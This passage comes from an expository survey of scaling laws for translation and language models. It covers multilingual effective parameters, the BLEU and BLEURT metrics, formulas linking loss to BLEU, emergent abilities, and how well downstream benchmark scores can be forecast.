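A multilingual model divides its capacity among language pairs, and the developer influences the division by choosing how often each pair appears in training. Since this share affects only the multiplying constant, Fernandes and colleagues write the law for a pair with share w as

L(N, w) = β(w) · N^(−α) + L∞

They then asked how large a model trained on that pair alone would have to be to reach the same loss. Because α and L∞ are the same for both models, the floors cancel out, and the answer is

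Neff = N · (β(1) / β(w))^(1/α)

Neff is the effective number of parameters for a language pair. Neff/N does not depend on N, so a developer can measure it on small models and apply it to a large one. Suppose a pair effectively has 15% of the parameters and α is 0.3, an invented value. The multilingual model's reducible loss on that pair is then 1.8 times that of a model of the same total size trained only on that pair, whether the models have 100 million parameters or a billion.

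For translation out of English into two languages, each pair's effective fraction of the model's parameters was roughly equal to its share of the training data, but higher for pairs with small shares. A model that saw German in only 5% of its examples had more than three times the effective capacity for German that 5% of its parameters would provide. For translation from German into English, it was more than six times. Fernandes and colleagues do not know whether the larger gain is specific to English or arises because encoders can share parameters across languages more easily than decoders.

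German gained no more from being paired with French than with Chinese, although translators and engineers often assume that related languages help each other. Each language pair had at least 600 million sentence pairs, so the result may not hold for a language with little text, which has more to gain from a related language.

Fernandes and colleagues could use a formula for the effective fraction to predict the loss at shares they had not tried, and laws fitted to two-language models also worked well for models trained on three. The evidence for a constant exponent is weaker at the smallest shares because it depends partly on estimated losses. Where a pair made up 5% of the data or less, the two largest models had not completed one pass through its text, so the researchers estimated what their losses would have been after longer training.

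General language models allow a similar shortcut. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained more than 100 decoder-only models on 23 languages, grouped into five families to keep the problem manageable. The shares of training data that worked best for models with 85 million parameters still worked well at 1.2 billion, about 14 times the size.

### Translation without an encoder

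Moving to decoder-only models raises the forecaster's question again, because it changes both the network and how it is trained. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared encoder-decoder models with several kinds of decoder-only model, including one in which each source token can attend to the whole source sentence and another in which it can attend only to earlier tokens, as in an ordinary language model.

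The gap between the designs narrowed as the models grew. This can happen even if the exponents are the same. If two designs have reducible losses of 0.4 and 0.3 nats and both losses halve, the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 nats, although the ratio is unchanged. Whether or not the exponents differ, comparing small models would exaggerate how much the design matters for larger ones.

The training objective affected translation quality more than removing the encoder did. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 412 million parameters on 100 languages. In translation out of English, the encoder-decoder model averaged 29.2 BLEU. A decoder-only model that could see the whole source sentence scored 0.4 points lower. An ordinary language model scored 0.9 points lower when it was trained to predict only the translation, but 7.5 points lower when it was also trained to predict the source sentence.

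Decoder-only models were better at translating between languages that had not appeared together in training. The main difficulty with these pairs is that models often write in the wrong language. The encoder-decoder model used the requested language in 24% of cases, and the best decoder-only model did so in 41%. In a smaller experiment with four languages, the encoder-decoder models usually had lower loss on these pairs but produced worse translations, largely because they often wrote in the wrong language, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked the two designs in the wrong order.

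Small details of the input format can also shift a curve. Caillaut and colleagues packed many sentence pairs into each training sequence, with a marker at the end of each pair. In training, a source sentence therefore almost always came after a marker. When they tested the models without one in front of the sentence, the results were much worse:

| Parameters | BLEU without the marker | BLEU with the marker |
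|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| 160 million | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| 410 million | 40.9 | 46.8 |

The 160-million-parameter model with the marker beat the 410-million-parameter model without it, so adding the marker improved the score more than a 2.5-fold increase in size did. A curve fitted to the scores without the marker would have reflected a formatting mistake as well as the effect of scale.

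The constants fitted by Caillaut and colleagues also suggest that adding training data is more efficient than adding parameters. The researchers estimate that their 160-million-parameter model would match the 410-million-parameter one if it trained on about twice as much text, which would take slightly less compute than training the larger model. For the same compute, making a model deeper had the same effect on loss as making it wider, but the wider models ran faster.

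### General language models at WMT

Caillaut and colleagues also found that, on ordinary text, their 410-million-parameter model was about as good as the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so training on translation alone made up for a twentyfold difference in size. Much larger general models have since overtaken specialised systems at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where people judge competing systems. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 won the most human comparisons that year, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the language models on every task. According to Lingohub, a translation software company, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs.

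Forecasters cannot use these rankings to extend a scaling curve, because the leading models differ from the commercial translation engines in size, training text and post-training, and a ranking does not separate the effects of these differences. The rankings do show that forecasters can no longer assume the best translation system is one trained only to translate.

A general model has to be prompted to translate and, unlike a specialised system, it can misunderstand or ignore the request. Caillaut and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a general model with low translation scores, often explained its translations after being told not to. They think this accounts for most of its deficit. Other models answer a question instead of translating it. The WMT programme for 2026, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a set of sentences to test whether models refuse to translate or write more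 than the translation.

In 2026, the organisers also attached instructions to every text in the main task, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or keep a file format intact. WMT (2026) counts failure to follow them as a translation error. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that puts the instruction in the model's prompt. The second model used to choose between candidate translations also assesses how faithfully each one follows the instruction. Forecasting a score on this task therefore requires predicting whether a model will follow the instructions as well as how well it translates.

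## Turning translation loss into translation quality

A low loss means that a model gives high probability to the words a human translator chose, but users read the translation that the model writes itself. Predicting the quality of that translation requires a second formula, which converts loss into a translation quality score. Researchers have proposed two such formulas, and both fail on some test sets.

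### What BLEU and BLEURT measure

BLEU measures how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) at IBM introduced it in *BLEU* as a cheap substitute for human judges, who could take months to evaluate a system. The usual form is

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of words in the machine translation that also appear in the reference, and p2, p3 and p4 are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. A word counts only as many times as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" more often than that does not raise p1. BP is a penalty for short output. For a translation of c words and a reference of r words, it equals 1 if c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r.

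Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday" and a model writes "The committee will publish the report on Friday". The model's sentence matches the reference on 7 of its 8 words, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. The second "the" does not count as a match because the reference contains the word only once. The product of these shares is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5, so the sentence scores 50. The table compares it with three other translations of the same sentence.

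| Model's translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The committee will publish the report on Friday | 50 |
| The committee will publish its report on Monday | 84 |
| The committee will publish | 37 |
| On Friday the committee is going to release its report | 0 |

The translation with the wrong day scores highest. The last translation is correct but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

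Papineni and colleagues expected such errors to average out over a large test set, and they calculated BLEU over the whole set at once. In their test, on about 500 sentences translated from Chinese, BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. The better human translator scored only 26 against two reference translations, and 35 against four. A BLEU score is therefore not the percentage of a translation that is correct, and scores from different test sets are not comparable.

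BLEURT is a metric that predicts how a human would rate a machine translation, given a reference translation. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built it by training BERT, an existing language model, on human ratings. They had only a few thousand ratings for some experiments, so they first trained the model on 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by replacing or deleting words in Wikipedia sentences or by translating the sentences into another language and back. This taught the model to tell a harmless rewording from a change of meaning.

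On translations into English from a 2017 competition, BLEURT's scores for single sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. Sellam and colleagues warn that a metric trained on old ratings may fail to distinguish the best systems of later years, because translation keeps improving.

Many researchers now prefer COMET, another learned metric, which also uses the source sentence. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) switches from BLEU to COMET partway through because COMET agrees better with human judges. But the main studies of loss and translation quality used BLEU.

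### An exponential relation

Gordon and colleagues found that BLEU rose exponentially as the loss of their small translation models fell:

BLEU ≈ C · e^(−kL)

BLEU can be modeled as Ce^(−kL), where L is the loss in nats and C and k are constants to fit. If k is 1, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats raises BLEU by about 10%, for example from 30 to 33.

They offer an intuition for this shape. The quantity e^(−L), which is one divided by the perplexity, is roughly the share p of words that would match the reference if the model wrote a translation of the same length by drawing each word at random from its predicted probabilities. If each word matched independently, the shares for sequences of two, three and four words would be p², p³ and p⁴. The geometric mean of all four shares would be p^2.5, which gives the exponential relation with k = 2.5.

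In reality the matches are not independent, and Gordon and colleagues point out that the share of matching word pairs is not the square of the share of matching words. Translation systems also search for a probable sentence instead of drawing words at random. The intuition helps explain why the curve is exponential, but a forecaster still has to fit k.

The relation was fairly reliable for good translations but became noisy below about 15 BLEU. Both constants, C and k, could differ between language pairs. In the Japanese–English models that Gordon and colleagues reanalysed, changing the vocabulary changed C but did not seem to affect k. This fits poorly with the 2020 language-model study's assumption that a new tokenizer multiplies every loss by roughly the same factor, because that would change k and not C. A forecaster who changes the vocabulary needs to train at least one new model to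 find the new C.

### Forecasting the value of new translations

When data are the main limit on loss, the exponential relation and the data law from the same study combine into

BLEU(D) = C · exp[−k · (Dc / D)^αD]

where D is the amount of training data. Gordon and colleagues used this to estimate what a buyer would get by paying translators to produce more training text for Tagalog–English and Swahili–English. Each dataset had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs. They predicted that about $60,000 of new translations would roughly double either dataset and raise BLEU by 10 to 15 points.

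At their assumed price of 10 cents a word, $60,000 buys 600,000 words. They also assumed about 5 bytes per word, which makes 3 MB of text, or 6 MB counting both languages. That matches their overall figure of about one cent per byte.

They do not list the fitted constants for these languages, but an invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats and a BLEU score of 15, and k is 0.9. With the German–English data exponent of 0.35, doubling the data lowers the loss by 22%, or 0.65 nats. This multiplies BLEU by e^(0.9 × 0.65), or about 1.8, raising it from 15 to 27. If k were about 20% lower or higher, at 0.7 or 1.1, the gain would be 9 or 16 points instead of 12, which is a large difference for the buyer.

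In this example, C, the BLEU score that the formula predicts for a loss of zero, is about 223. BLEU cannot exceed 100, so the formula must fail before the loss reaches zero. The formula is safer for predicting the effect of one doubling of the data than of several.

Gordon and colleagues fitted their curves to models trained on between 50% and 100% of each dataset, so they used a twofold range of data to predict the effect of another doubling. They say the relation between loss and BLEU is noisy at this scale, which makes the forecast less precise and less reliable. They advise buying translations in small batches and updating the forecast after each one. That seems sensible, since a first batch would show whether k was badly wrong before the buyer had spent most of the money.

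Gordon and colleagues also warn that a high BLEU score would not mean that a system translates Tagalog well in general, because test sets for languages with little data usually cover a narrow range of subjects. Better evaluation methods might reveal more, but the researchers do not know whether scores from those methods would be as predictable as BLEU.

### A power law instead

Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a different formula to Google's larger models:

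BLEU = cB · L^(−pB)

where cB and pB are constants. The table compares the two formulas, with invented constants chosen so that both give 30 BLEU, and the same slope, at a loss of 1 nat (k = 1 and pB = 1).

| Loss (nats) | BLEU, exponential | BLEU, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 75 |

The Google models' losses on one of the main web test sets ranged from about 0.8 to 1.05 nats. The two formulas give almost the same values over that range, so a good fit there is little evidence for one over the other. The choice between them matters only for forecasts well outside the range.

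Irreducible loss limits how far a forecaster can extrapolate BLEU. If the loss on a test set cannot fall below 0.7 nats, the formulas in the table predict a maximum BLEU of 40 or 43, however large the model. A forecaster who doesn't estimate this floor could promise scores that no model trained in the same way will reach.

The power law fit large, fully trained models. Small models and models early in training sometimes deviated from it, and models with only 2 to 6 decoder layers did better than it predicted.

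### Lower loss with worse translations

The power law held only on target-original test sets, which use naturally written text as the reference. On these sets, larger models had lower loss and higher BLEU throughout the range Ghorbani and colleagues tested.

On source-original sets, where the reference is a translation, the loss also kept falling as models grew, but BLEU levelled off and then dropped. The largest models scored below medium-sized ones at every stage of training, so overly long training did not cause the drop. The extended version of the study reports the same pattern.

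Gordon and colleagues could not have observed it, because all their models were smaller than the Google ones.

The power law itself would predict some levelling off. Loss on source-original sets was already close to its floor in models of a few hundred million parameters, so little improvement was left to convert into BLEU. But a formula in which BLEU always rises as loss falls cannot explain the drop in BLEU.

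The drop is possible because the loss and BLEU depend on different things. Loss depends on the probability of the reference, while BLEU depends on the one translation that the system outputs, which is usually the most probable one it can find. An invented example with one sentence shows how they can move apart:

| Translation | Probability, smaller model | Probability, larger model |
|---|---|---|
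| A, which the human translator wrote | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B, worded differently | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All others together | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The loss on the whole sentence falls from 1.20 to 1.05 nats because the larger model gives A a higher probability. But B is now the most probable translation, so the system outputs it, and BLEU falls if B shares fewer phrases with A than the smaller model's output did. B may be a worse translation or only a different one.

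If B is different but no worse, the problem is in the references. A large model that writes richer, more natural German than the translator did could match the translator's wording less closely while its translations stay as good or improve. The simplicity of translated text may explain why the loss reaches its floor early, but Ghorbani and colleagues do not show that it also explains the drop in BLEU.

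They repeated the analysis with BLEURT to check whether BLEU was misleading, and the scores followed the same pattern. BLEURT gives more credit for paraphrases, so this is evidence that exact word matching is not the only cause. The references may still be at fault, because BLEURT compares each translation with the same ones. Human judges who see only the source and the translation could resolve this, and other researchers could run that test because Google released the output of all its models. A metric that needs no reference would be cheaper than human judges. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, uses a reference-free version of COMET.

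The search method is another possible cause. Google's system used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps the four most probable partial translations at each step. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the search settings for their baseline model and did not adjust them for other sizes, so the largest models may have produced worse translations than they were capable of. But BLEU still rose on target-original sets with the same settings. For the settings to explain the difference, they would have to do less harm on those sets, or the larger gains there would have to hide the harm. Repeating the search with settings tuned for each model would test this directly.

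Each of these explanations is a problem for forecasting. People mostly use English–German systems to translate text originally written in English, and source-original test sets imitate this. If the references are the cause, BLEU scores large models too low in the most realistic test. If the search is the cause, developers lose part of the gain from a larger model unless they also tune the search.

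### Encoder-heavy models at equal loss

On target-original test sets, models with a larger encoder translated better than models with a larger decoder at the same loss. The power laws fitted to encoder-heavy models also had larger exponents, so these models' BLEU scores rose faster as the loss fell.

This complicates the advice to put more than half of a model's parameters in the decoder, which was based on loss alone. A developer who cares about translation quality has to compare the BLEU scores of encoder-heavy and decoder-heavy models of the same total size.

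Ghorbani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why loss and BLEU are related differently in encoder-heavy and decoder-heavy models, but they tested neither. Beam search may work less well with deep decoders, or the two kinds of model may learn to fit the data in different ways. Until someone tests these explanations, a forecaster should not fit a conversion from loss to BLEU on one kind of model and apply it to the other.

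### Pretraining on different languages

A model's training history can also break the relation. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained copies of a 3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model on up to about 130 billion tokens of web text in English, German, French, Romanian or a mixture of two of these. At intervals during pretraining, they finetuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of translated sentences, and then measured its BLEU score and its loss on the translation task. The conference version is titled *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*.

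When the pretraining text was half in the source language and half in the target language, BLEU followed a logarithmic law:

BLEU(Dp) = [log(A · Dp^α)]^β

Dp is the number of pretraining tokens, and A, α and β are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the law to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining, and it predicted the later ones well. The table shows what the published constants imply for English-to-German translation.

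| Tokens of translated text for finetuning | BLEU after 10 billion pretraining tokens | BLEU after 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 12 | 18 |
| 31 million | 15 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 30 | 32 |

Pretraining helps most when translated text is scarce. With 3 billion tokens of it, a model without any pretraining did almost as well.

The constants have no clear meaning. The fitted α is 9 in the first row of the table and about 10 million in the last, although the curves look much alike. Four data points barely determine the constants, so a forecaster should compare the predicted scores instead.

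To measure how well the pretraining text matches a translation task, Isik and colleagues defined an alignment score:

alignment = Ps · Pt + 0.7 · Ps + 0.8 · Pt

where Ps and Pt are the shares of the pretraining text in the source and target languages. An even mixture of the two scores 1, text only in the target language scores 0.8, text only in the source language scores 0.7, and text in unrelated languages scores 0.

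When a model was pretrained only on English and then finetuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English-to-French translations, its BLEU score rose at first, as the logarithmic law predicted. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, BLEU fluctuated and sometimes fell, even though the loss on the same task kept improving along a smooth power law. The same thing happened after pretraining only on German or only on Romanian, but not after pretraining only on French. BLEU also departed from the logarithmic law in a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, after English-only pretraining.

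BLEU's reliance on exact matches probably doesn't explain the fluctuations, since COMET scores fluctuated too. Short translations don't explain them either, since the brevity penalty never applied. Isik and colleagues suspect that a model gains more from pretraining in the language it will write. As evidence, they note that models pretrained only on the target language did almost as well as those pretrained on both.

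For English-to-German translation, however, BLEU followed the law even when the model was pretrained only on French or only on Romanian, which gives an alignment score of 0. The law failed for English-to-French translation after English-only pretraining, which has a score of 0.7. A forecaster therefore cannot use the alignment score to predict whether BLEU will keep rising.

Isik and colleagues present the English–French results as a counterexample to the exponential relation of Gordon and colleagues. In some cases, BLEU and the loss rose together. For English–German, the two were consistently related, in line with the earlier study. Testing only English–German would therefore have suggested that loss reliably predicts translation quality.

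These experiments measured loss on the translation task itself, after finetuning. Pretraining loss is less directly related to translation, so there is no reason to expect it to predict translation quality better. Isik and colleagues recommend measuring translation quality at regular intervals during pretraining, and treating a score that stops rising steadily as a sign that the pretraining text does not suit the task. This detects a failure early but does not predict it, because scores from the first few checkpoints can fit the law even when later scores do not.

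Even for one task and one metric, then, how loss converts to quality depends on the pretraining text, the shape of the model and the original language of the test sentences. A forecaster has to fit this relationship under the planned model's conditions and check it with real translations during training. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same loss can also differ on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They suggest this is partly because the average loss gives every token equal weight. In the example about the committee's report, confusing "Friday" with "Monday" changes only one word out of eight, but a reader who relies on the translation will turn up on the wrong day.

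## Turning loss into scores on other tasks

A model's average loss can improve while the model gets worse at following instructions, because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on an instruction. Suppose 0.5% of the held-out tokens do, and the loss on them rises from 1.0 nats in one model to 1.5 in the next. The typical probability of the right token then falls from 37% to 22%, which users would probably notice. But the average over all tokens rises by only 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.0025 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that random starting values alone make the losses of otherwise identical runs differ by about 0.02 nats. To move the average by that much, the loss on the instruction tokens would have to rise by 4 nats, which would push the typical probability of the right token below 1%.

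In practice, loss on the other tokens would probably fall at the same time. If it falls by 0.05 nats, the average still falls by 0.047, and a chart of average loss looks normal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring loss separately on the relevant tokens, if they know which tokens are relevant. Ge and colleagues automate the choice by adding a small layer to a language model that gives each token in 550 sample texts a weight. They adjust the weights until the weighted loss predicts benchmark scores. In tests on more than 50 public models and six benchmarks, the mean squared error was about 0.001, so a typical prediction was off by about 3 percentage points. However, the weights are fitted to the scores of existing models, so the method works only for behaviour that someone already tests.

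*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also argues that averaging hides useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted S-shaped curve.

### Scores that require every token to be right

Many tests count an answer as correct only if all of it is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n tokens right in a row with probability

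p^n = e^(−n · loss)

where the loss is −ln p. For 20 tokens, the success rate is 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99, although the loss per token has fallen by only 0.04 nats.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | 5 tokens all right | 20 tokens all right | Average number wrong out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
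| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

Viewed alone, the 20-token success rate could make it look as if the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, which means that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score often creates the jump.

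They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers jumped at the largest sizes. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with the 1% success rate in the table would more often than not get all the answers wrong on a test of 50 questions.

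The pattern extended to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported there appeared under one of two scores. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full marks if the right option is the most probable and none otherwise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The jump still matters to users, because a reply that breaks a word limit has failed, however many of its tokens were right. A forecaster can use a smoother score to see improvement before the jump, but converting that score back to a success rate magnifies any error. If p turns out to be 0.98 instead of 0.99, the success rate over 20 tokens is 67% instead of 82%.

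### GPT-4's coding scores

OpenAI made an early public forecast of a task score for a large model. As well as GPT-4's loss, the company predicted how often the model would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and went directly from compute to score, with the formula

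−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for four of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

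This was a real forecast over a wide range of compute, but the formula applies only to problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because researchers cannot estimate very low pass rates reliably. It therefore could not have predicted an ability that the small models lacked, which is the hardest case. An accurate forecast of the average log pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that passes both about 9.5% of the time, but its average pass rate is 45.5%. OpenAI also noted that some abilities remained hard to predict, including tasks on which larger models had done worse.

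### Forecasting in two steps

More commonly, forecasters predict loss from compute, then predict the score from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several variations of this method, such as replacing the general loss with the loss on the task itself, or inferring a model's overall ability from the benchmark scores of public models.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the two-step method with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained them on three collections of web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. For the first step, they used

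L(C, M) = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where M is the number of tokens per parameter. This is the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with equal exponents for size and data, rewritten in terms of compute. It lets a forecaster predict the loss of a small model with an unusually long training run. For the second step, they used

Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

where Err is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. With invented values of 0.85, 2 and 0.7, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 nats lowers the error rate from 61% to 50%. The success rate rises exponentially as loss falls, as Gordon and colleagues had found for BLEU. The all-or-nothing formula above is the special case in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens.

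Loss forecasts based on five small runs were accurate to within 0.7% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the small runs. The error was about the same for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

Gadre and colleagues needed more evidence to forecast scores, so they added a larger run to the fit, which raised its total compute elevenfold. They then predicted the scores of a model trained with 20 times that total. The table shows the gap between the predicted and measured error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the measured rate.

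| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The forecasts for the average are impressive, but those for single tasks are often too poor to use. If the true error rate on a task is 40%, a forecast that is 80% too high predicts 72%. Forecast errors on different tasks partly cancel out in an average. That helps a developer who wants a generally better model, but an average score, like the average loss, can obscure a large drop on one task. If a model's score on one of 17 tasks drops by 10 points, the average drops by only 0.6 points.

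The 0.05% error in the table is probably also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the second fit, the error for RedPajama rose to 10.64%. They also started with 46 tasks and kept only the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but it removes the tasks on which small models show no ability, for which a forecast would be most valuable. They tested only base models and left post-training to later work.

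### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss.

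For eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of these tasks, MMLU and the Chinese test C-Eval, consist of exam questions, and the other two are English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models scored close to chance on the four tasks, so their results alone would have given a forecaster no sign of the loss at which scores would begin to improve.

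These results answer part of the argument that emergence comes from the choice of score. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous measure, the probability of the right answer, and still found the threshold. They also tried the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found that emergent abilities in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under this score. Du and colleagues' models did improve on it before the threshold, but they point out that this need not mean a model has learned anything about the questions. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold,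 the models never did better than 0.75.

I find this reply convincing for the exam questions.

 It is weaker for the word problems, where the researchers used only exact-match scoring.

Du and colleagues' value of 2.2 holds only for their training text and tokenizer, so a forecaster cannot apply it to another model. They also checked the published results of Meta's LLaMA models, which mostly followed one curve too, except that early in training the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) connects the thresholds to research that explains sudden improvement as a shift within the network from memorising examples to generalising from them. That may explain why thresholds exist, but it does not help a forecaster predict where they will occur.

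### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of Gadre and colleagues separately for each of the 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against a transformed version of the loss, and only 18 tasks (39%) came close to a straight line. They sorted the other 28 by whether scores got worse with scale, changed direction, improved but with a lot of noise, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

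The 39% is a share of tasks in one set of experiments, not of forecasts that came true. Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might sort some tasks differently. They count a task with a sharp rise as irregular even if an S-shaped curve fits it well, although such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Some tasks may also have been too hard for models of this size. The count is still a useful warning, because the tasks include widely used tests and a forecaster who picks one has no guarantee of a smooth curve.

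It is consistent with the accurate forecasts for the 17-task average, which included only tasks that had passed a screening. The table of single-task errors already showed how irregular individual tasks can be.

Small changes to the experiment could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured the loss of both on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on program code, even though the CoQA scores were the same. This is probably because C4 is filtered for English, so models trained on it have a high loss on code even when they handle conversation well.

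Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared results on ten tasks with those of a second research group that had used some of the same training text. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. For another task, the test software had marked wrong answers as correct, and they excluded it from their analysis.

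*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes scaling laws for task scores as much noisier than those for loss. A forecaster should therefore plot the curve for the specific task, using the planned prompts and scoring, before extrapolating it.

### Training text and the relation between losses

The CoQA reversal suggests that the relation between loss and ability depends on what a model has read. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this by changing one part of the training at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to test questions. The two followed a power law with a floor on each side:

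Ltest = K · (Ltext − Etext)^κ + Etest

Here K and κ are fitted constants, and Etext and Etest are the lowest losses a model can reach on each kind of text after training on a given collection.

Changing the training text moved this curve a long way, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it only slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a Transformer, which looks back at each token, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text instead.

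| Training text | Network | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but their loss on the correct answers to test questions differed by 0.74. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational content, and the gap was largest on the exam questions in MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in an everyday situation. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did worse on the test questions than those trained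 on FineWeb-Edu.

Lourie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments. When the mixture of training text stayed fixed, models with equal loss had similar abilities, even if the researchers chose the architecture at random. The curve relating loss to score differed greatly from task to task and did not always slope in the same direction.

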